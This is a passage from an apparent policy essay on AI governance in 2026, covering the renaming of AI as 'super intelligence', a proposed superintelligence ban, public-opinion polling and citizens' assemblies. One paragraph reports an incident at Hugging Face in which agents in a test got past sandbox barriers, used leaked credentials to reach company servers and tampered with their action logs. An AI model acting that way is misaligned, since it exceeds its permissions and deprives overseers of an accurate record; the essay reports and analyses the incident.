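A laboratory could measure the savings more fairly by giving two teams the same model and budget, and having one build an agent and the other a tool whose recommendations people carry out. Equal budgets matter because a tool might otherwise fail only for lack of money. Meta's spending forecast for 2026 was more than three thousand times what LawZero started with, so the lack of a finished Scientist AI is poor evidence that the idea can't work.

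A change in the law would provide the most direct evidence. If one country introduced strict liability with safe harbours for tools, researchers could see whether developers redesigned their products to qualify and whether customers kept buying them. If customers switched to AI agents from abroad as soon as they could, Branwen's argument would have held under regulation as well as in an unregulated market.

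Liability would do little to change armed forces' incentives, because governments rarely let people sue them for what their weapons do. Branwen notes that American officials had insisted they would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would review only afterward. A general who fears that an enemy's drones will react faster has a strong reason to let drones act without human approval, and only an agreement that also binds the enemy would remove that reason.

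## The US renaming of AI as "super intelligence" and the bill to ban it

An agreement between armies or companies has to name what it forbids, and in September 2026 American politicians gave "superintelligence", the most obvious name, a second meaning. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would call AI "super intelligence". A day later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to outlaw superintelligence. They meant one type of AI, whereas Trump meant all of it. Spelling is the easiest way to tell the two uses apart, since the government writes two capitalised words and the industry usually writes one.

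### From a speech to an order

Trump complained in the speech that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"*). He promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in", and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. He also compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to climate change, which he considers a hoax. Trump had been looking for a new name for days, amid protests over data centres and worry about jobs (Walker, 2026). It was unclear whether he meant to invoke the existing meaning of "superintelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, also pointed out that Trump was taking over an existing technical term.

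Trump had asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to vote on the name. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" beat it in another, with 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. The voters were self-selected, and the polls measured which name they preferred, not what they thought it meant.

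On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to the order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), today's systems do much more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds, in Stanciuc's summary, that the name "artificial intelligence" implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

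Engelbart aimed to amplify human ingenuity, and IBM gave a similar reason for preferring "augmented intelligence". Trump therefore used a justification from the co-intelligence vision for a name from the superintelligence vision. Machines that make people more inventive call for different policies from machines that surpass them, and the name doesn't show which kind the government intends to encourage. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

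### What agencies have to write

Executive departments and agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. They need not change existing regulations, contracts, grants or earlier presidential actions. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal law still covers the same technologies as before.

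The scope stays the same because Trump borrowed the legal definition of "artificial intelligence" from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. The definition covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes Deep Blue and even an email filter that predicts which messages are spam, though neither comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition.

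Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Kratsios also had to consider changes to references to AI in existing statutes, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. No draft seems to have become public by early December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the official one. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, since he had to submit his proposal but not publish it.

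If he keeps the broad definition, Congress would be adopting a new name for something it already has a name for. Requiring a high level of ability would exclude most of the systems that agencies have just started calling SI, and the government would need another word for those. Wiley Rein expects the draft to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he promoted American SI and opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Those policy positions don't help him decide how capable a system has to be to count as SI.

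### Uneven compliance

Giella found that officials mostly used the new name, but inconsistently. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, an international agreement on the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards for SI in science, but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, an acronym that would no longer fit if "AI" were changed to "SI".

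These may not be breaches. The Energy Department told its staff on 14 October that they need not update published content, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026). Scientists may well have named their projects before the order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has more influence on vocabulary outside government, because companies follow its voluntary standards for managing AI risks. It has announced that it is adding the new term to its communications.

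The day after the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat whose party had just won the midterm elections, predicted that Congress would not use "SI" from the following year. He made an exception, in line with the term's older meaning, for a leading language model that is close to the "high bar" of super intelligence or has reached it.

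Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". On 27 October he urged *The Wall Street Journal* to adopt "SI" and promised to remove the old phrase from relevant documents "and everything else". He can instruct federal agencies to use the new term, but the First Amendment would make it very hard to force newspapers or private companies to do the same.

### Policies older than the name

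The government's policy of promoting AI and regulating it lightly is at least twenty months older than the new name. Trump made American dominance in AI official policy in a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), which uses the same statutory definition. He issued another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that December. In a third order, in June 2026, he told agencies to protect federal computer systems against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All three orders call the technology artificial intelligence.

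The idea for the "Super Intelligence Force" predates the renaming. Trump had called for an "AI Force" before his UN speech, and the name changed within weeks. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported the renamed force on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence in charge and the vice president and treasury secretary as members.

The order itself has modest legal effects. It requires agencies to use certain words, and it required Kratsios to draft a definition. The renaming could lead to a change in what the law covers, but only if Congress votes to adopt a definition with a different scope.

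### The accord

On the day of the order, company leaders signed an accord after a White House meeting with technology executives. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the accord as separate from the order, while Stanciuc treats the signatures as part of the order. She lists six signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Compton's account is more plausible, because a president doesn't need company leaders' signatures to instruct federal agencies.

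*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that the leaders committed their companies to regulating themselves under a voluntary framework. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A voluntary framework has no penalties of its own, so a company that breaks its word risks embarrassment. Companies that never signed, such as future competitors, can ignore the framework without consequence.

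Such promises can gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely told its customers that it followed the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as deceptive. An agency that buys AI could also write the promises into its contracts. Both would depend on officials who wanted to hold the companies to their promises, and the administration had just announced that it would rather cooperate with the companies.

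### The call for a prohibition

Opponents had campaigned against superintelligence by name long before Trump adopted the word. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit Aguirre is affiliated with, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

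The statement defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories also welcomed AI tools for the health and prosperity they might bring. They were therefore asking for roughly what Aguirre wants.

The conditions for lifting the prohibition are hard to apply. Nobody has the job of declaring that scientists agree, and many scientists would want to see tests before agreeing that a superintelligence is controllable. Supporters can reply that regulators already require companies to show that new drugs are safe before selling them, though drug companies can test on a few volunteers first and stop if something goes wrong. For superintelligence, researchers would have to rely on weaker systems, on theory, or on safeguards good enough to contain an actual superintelligence, and they disagree about how much any of these would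 prove.

The institute's 2023 open letter used a different kind of threshold. It asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. This kind of threshold dates quickly, and the leading models of 2026 are all far beyond GPT-4, but renaming AI does not change what it refers to.

### The bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, mainly criticizes the ban on precursor traits. It argues that a bill aimed at future AI would also cover systems that people already use.

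Legislators have a good reason to list precursors. They could enforce a ban on superintelligence alone only after somebody had built one, and if the people who fear losing control are right, a court order would then be too late. But a system can have the precursor traits without being a superintelligence, so banning those traits will inevitably involve some overreach.

How much a ban would cover depends on the trait it forbids. A law against any AI that can work for hours without supervision would cover programming agents that companies already sell, and Reason's objection would be correct. If the law instead forbade any AI that can carry out AI research from the first idea to the finished result without people, few if any of the systems tested by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues would have qualified. But by the time a system clearly did, its developer might already have set it to work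 on its successor.

Suppose 500 systems are on the market, two of which could start runaway self-improvement. A ban based on a broad list of traits might cover 100 systems, including both dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones. A narrow list might cover only three systems but miss one of the dangerous ones. Someone who expects that miss to end in catastrophe will accept the 98 mistaken bans, while someone who considers the catastrophe far-fetched will object that 98 developers are being punished for nothing. The objection is stronger if the punishment is criminal, because developers should be able to find out beforehand whether a project is illegal.

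In November Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address much of Reason's objection, but Weston and Foerster's classification shows that the law would have to define "self-improvement" carefully. Banning models that produce training data for later models would halt routine work at the leading laboratories, while banning changes that no person has approved would leave most of that work legal.

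The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

### One word, two senses

The order and the bill use "super intelligence" differently, which would confuse public discussion more than it would confuse courts. When Congress defines a term in an act, courts apply that definition, and a president can't amend it by executive order. If the ban passed, a prosecutor would have to show that a system met the act's definition, even if an agency's website called the system SI.

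| Text | What the word covers there | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal laws on AI | They say "artificial intelligence" | None |
| New federal web pages and reports | Any AI under the 2021 definition | New name for the same systems |
| California state documents | They keep "artificial intelligence" | None |
| The 2025 statement | AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything | None, but readers may misunderstand it |
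| The ban, if it passed | Whatever the act defines | None |
| A private contract with no definition | What the parties meant | None directly, but more room for dispute |

The renaming could cost somebody money in the case shown in the last row. Dickey warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not others. For example, a company might sell payroll software that predicts how much overtime a client's staff will work. The company would correctly answer yes to a question on a federal form about whether the product uses SI. If a private customer's contract forbids "superintelligence" without defining it, the company would naturally say that it complies. Both answers are honest, but a customer who wanted to get out of the contract could produce the federal form as evidence. Defining the term in the contract would prevent the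 dispute.

A threshold is useful only if some systems fall below it. Imagine that an agency has 1,000 AI systems, three of which come close to superintelligence in the older sense, and that an old instruction tells staff to report any "superintelligent" system to the security office. The office expects three reports. If staff read the instruction in the official sense, it gets 1,000. At an hour per report, one person would need 25 working weeks to read them all, and the three that matter could be anywhere among them. The agency would soon need another word to distinguish those three systems, as "superintelligence" once did.

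Warnings are easier to misread than rules because they rarely define their terms. Alexandr Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" nearly eight weeks after the government had officially declared that its era had begun. A reader who took the official usage literally could think Wang was worried about software that had existed for years, such as email filters. Trump mixed the two senses himself on 4 December, when he said, "Sometimes it might be too super," and then called the new term much more accurate. His caution makes sense for machines that surpass people, but much less sense for AI in general, which includes payroll software.

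The bill would not ban all AI, but the renaming also makes it easy for opponents to say it would, because the government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reason's objection is to the precursor traits the bill would outlaw, and it would apply even if Trump had not renamed AI. Drafters of such a law can avoid the confusion by defining the banned systems by what they can do, or by a quantity such as Aguirre's limits on computation, since neither definition depends on what AI is called.

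### Sinha's objection to both names

Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, thinks restoring the older sense would not be enough. In an essay published the day before the order, Sinha argues that "artificial intelligence" was itself branding. McCarthy chose the term largely to set the Dartmouth project apart from cybernetics, the study of control and communication then led by Norbert Wiener. People have measured computers against human minds ever since. Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern and derails regulation, whether the speaker is promising utopia or warning of rogue machines.

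Sinha's alternative starts from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that the things one word covers may share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those among relatives. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has treated privacy this way, as a cluster of separate protections. For AI, this suggests separate rules for, say, software that ranks job applicants and agents that can log in to other people's computers, because they can do different kinds of damage.

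The renaming is a small test of Sinha's claim. Trump changed the name but kept the definition, so the law covers the same systems as before. A metaphor evidently does little harm to a statute that describes systems by what they do. It could still affect which problems politicians think are worth regulating, but Trump's record doesn't establish this, because he also opposed strict regulation under the old name.

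Sinha's argument about how people describe accidents is stronger. Reports of the incident at Hugging Face described "rogue agency" and agents breaking out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. In Sinha's plainer account, agents in a test got past internal barriers, used leaked credentials to reach the company's servers, and tampered with the logs of their actions. This version makes it easier to ask who leaked the credentials and who was supervising the test. But the tampering is just as alarming when described this way, so the fear of losing control doesn't depend on the metaphors. A legislature could require developers to prevent each of these acts without using the word "intelligence".

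## What the public expects, and whether wording changes it

Trump renamed AI because he thought the old name made it sound fake, and Sinha objects to both names because they misdirect public concern. Trump and Sinha agree that words change what people think of the technology. In the essay *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, Gardels (2026) assumes the same about warnings.

Researchers can test whether wording changes people's answers by running a survey experiment. They randomly assign people to read different wordings, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large and their answers differ clearly, the wording almost certainly caused the difference.

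### Headlines and labels

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS. They tested whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about the harm AI already does, as critics of superintelligence rhetoric claim. In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of immediate harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

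*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open whether warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking participants to divide a research budget between the two kinds of harm, though the participants wouldn't be the officials who control real budgets.

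Some critics also argue that warnings of extinction attract investment, which draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting faster development led to more warnings.

A label can affect how people see a system even when nobody mentions danger. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer and colleagues (2021) noticed that researchers studying trust in decision-making software described it to participants in very different ways, such as "a well-trained algorithm" or a computer capable of artificial intelligence. They ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, to test whether the term matters. It changed how complex people thought a system was, and also affected evaluations such as how much they trusted it.

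When two studies find different levels of trust in software, part of the difference may come from what each study called it. The effect could well be smaller outside a survey, because a nurse who has used a program for a month can judge it by experience, while the survey participants had little information besides the name.

Neither team compared "superintelligence" with "tool" or "assistant". That comparison is hard to design because the words mean different things, so someone who fears a superintelligence more than a tool may be reacting to a real difference in meaning. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to give all participants the same detailed description of one system, such as a program that drafts a hospital's staff rota for a manager to approve, but call it a superintelligence for half of them and an assistant for the rest.

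*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll that asked Americans to choose between two statements, one about replacement and one about something close to augmentation. Sixty-four per cent agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36 per cent preferred the statement that AI will help people find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks". This poll was not an experiment either, so it shows which statement respondents found more convincing, but not whether reading one would have changed their minds. The statements also differ in scope, since the first covers most tasks and the second only most routine tasks.

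### How fast is too fast?

Pollsters have asked Americans about the pace of AI in several ways. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls with their exact questions.

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | Too fast, slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence" is going too fast, too slowly or about right | 59% |
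| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Whether companies should stop, slow down, continue or speed up the development of "powerful AI systems" | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% |

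CBS and Quinnipiac polled American adults within two weeks of each other, and both offered four choices, from stopping to speeding up. Yet 12 per cent said companies should stop in the CBS poll, compared with 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll. Sampling error could account for about four points of the 22-point gap between the polls' totals.

Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of the rest. Its options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", so a respondent could take "stop" to mean a short wait for a sensible purpose. CBS gave no reason for stopping. But the two pollsters also recruit people differently, and Trump's speech to the United Nations came between the polls. To measure the effect of the safety clause, one pollster would have to include it for only a random half of its respondents.

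Republicans' answers suggest another effect of wording. In the three polls that asked whether AI was moving too fast and reported results by party, between 54 and 59 per cent of Republicans said yes. When CBS asked what companies should do about it, only 41 per cent wanted them to slow down or stop. Some people may think AI is moving too fast but not want to hold American companies back, for instance because they fear China would get ahead.

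None of these questions mentions superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) polled Americans about "Superhuman AI" in the same month it published its call for a prohibition. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. The shares total well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. Supporting both is consistent if the pause comes first, but it also suggests that many people were expressing general caution rather than choosing a policy.

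A pause "until safety is proven" sounds attractive partly because the phrase mentions a benefit of waiting but no drawback. A campaign for faster development could ask whether companies should delay possible cures for cancer, and most people would presumably say no. A fair question would describe the system, give the main reason on each side and let people answer that nobody should ever build it. Since Trump's order, some respondents may take "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the question would also have to avoid using that term on its own.

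### Concerned, and still using it

Survey wording affects how strongly Americans appear to lean for or against AI more than it affects which way they lean. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited people and finds more negative than positive views in all five. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 appeared to agree that the Holocaust is a myth, but the figure was 3 per cent when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

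In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited, a ratio of almost six to one. Another 37 per cent chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good, a ratio of less than two to one. Someone could therefore describe the public as hostile to AI by quoting Pew, or as divided by quoting Quinnipiac.

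The trend over time is also uncertain. When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the ratio was only about two to one. But at that time Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. By 2026 it asked simply about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Langer and colleagues found that such changes in terms can affect answers, so some of the growth in concern may come from the new wording. Most of the growth is probably real, since AI can now do far more alarming things than recognise pictures.

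Pollsters also have to decide whether to offer a "not sure" option. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that about a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions when Pew offers it. Without that option, those people have to pick a side or skip the question.

In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. These people don't necessarily expect extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could reasonably be very concerned, just as passengers would be if one flight in a hundred crashed.

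Many of the same people use AI regularly. Rainie and Anderson found that 65 per cent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week. Users said chatbots had taught them new things and sometimes gave better advice than family or friends. But 39 per cent of users felt they were becoming too dependent on the answers, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears about AI. Almost half put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. The most common fear was job loss, at 64 per cent, followed by cognitive dependency, at 56 per cent. Companies usually cite cures as a reason to build superintelligence, whereas people can become dependent on the chatbots they already have. Someone may therefore be hopeful about one and worried about the other, but has to give a single answer for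 both when pollsters ask only about "AI".

### Two groups looking at 2030

Opinion also depends on what people expect AI to be able to do. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), who carried out the research at Anthropic, asked American adults and the company's staff mostly the same questions. In August, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

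| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of it (workers only) | 75% of it |
| Think that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of the work they do now | 5% (workers only) | More than half |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
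| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth rates by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model rather than asking for the rates directly, so the figures depend on the model as well as the answers. Even the public's 5.4 per cent is about twice the usual American rate, and most respondents would probably be surprised that their answers implied such fast growth.

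The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. They also agreed that unemployment will be higher if AI takes over more of their own work. They therefore disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, and the researchers suggest this is because they have different experience of the technology. Employees use the newest models every day, so they know things most people don't. But they also chose to work at an AI company and may own part of it, so the gap between their 91 per cent and the public's 39 can't be put down to knowledge alone.

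The public sample came from an online panel that people had volunteered to join, the kind of sample Roser excludes. The researchers also left out "don't know" answers, which made up between 12 and 21 per cent of responses, depending on the question. Including them would lower the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

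When the researchers repeated the public survey between 17 and 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 per cent. With thousands of people in each sample, the rise is unlikely to be chance. Between the two surveys, Amodei had called for slower development, other company leaders had agreed with him, and Trump had given his speech. Any of these events might have caused the rise, or people might simply have started using better models. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a comparable group that had missed the news.

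### The worried West

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup and Microsoft surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also ranked near the top for worry.

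Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, had less positive results. Excitement and nervousness were almost equal, and the same people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. The two surveys covered different countries and used different questions, and both relied on translations of words such as "nervous", which may be stronger in one language than in another.

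Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that people in Southeast Asia are both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Their answers to pollsters' questions about AI may therefore partly reflect what they think of their governments. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, suggests that people already anxious about their lives may also be more anxious about AI, which could help explain the results in Egypt and Palestine.

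Frequent users of AI generally trust it more and worry about it less. Diego-Rosell said that Gallup can't tell whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust AI use it more. If trust comes first, a company that hopes to win over the public by putting an assistant on every phone may achieve little.

Attitudes have also changed surprisingly little in recent years. Ipsos recorded a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, but not much since, even though executives and campaigners have argued about superintelligence throughout that time. Their arguments may have cancelled each other out, or being able to try ChatGPT may have affected people more than anything they heard about AI.

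### Who should set the pace

Polls record what people think before they have had a reason to study a question. A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, a reason to study it. They hear evidence and argue about it for days or weeks before making recommendations. In the 2026 essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang propose that such an assembly decide how fast companies develop the most powerful AI. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

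Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang start from the events of 12 September. Amodei called for slower progress, Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still can't just slow down, because American officials fear that China would take the lead, and Chinese officials fear the same of the United States.

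They compare this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory that comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first.

Some invented numbers show how much trust this takes. Suppose a safe, shared pace is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A country that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to hold back can expect 2 from holding back itself, so it races. At 90 per cent it can expect 3.6, so it holds back. Holding back becomes the better choice above 75 per cent, and neither country has to force the other to do it.

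Landemore and Tang conclude that each country needs assurance about what the other is doing. That requires inspectors who can check whether companies are keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who work by arrangement with the companies and judge them against limits they set themselves. An assembly belonging to neither country could be easier to trust.

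The argument fails if a government believes that winning the race is worth more than a shared slowdown. If racing against a rival that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, a country does better by racing even when it is sure the rival will wait. Trump, who told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," seems to see the contest this way. An assembly could try to persuade him or his voters that nobody wins a race to build an uncontrollable machine, but inspections alone would not change his mind.

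Landemore and Tang's proposal fits some decisions better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends assemblies for judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing it. For example, an assembly could decide how much risk of losing control of AI is acceptable in return for earlier cures, while engineers estimate that risk. Its members would also have time to ask what "superintelligence" means and to object to a loaded question.

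But deliberation is slow. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, whose writer had earlier joined Tang and Andrew Sorota in calling for a global assembly, says that meetings would ideally be held in as many countries as possible over a few years, but that there is probably not enough time. A smaller assembly could report sooner, though people in countries without a member might see little reason to accept its decision. Either assembly would also need the American and Chinese governments to enforce a limit that neither had chosen.
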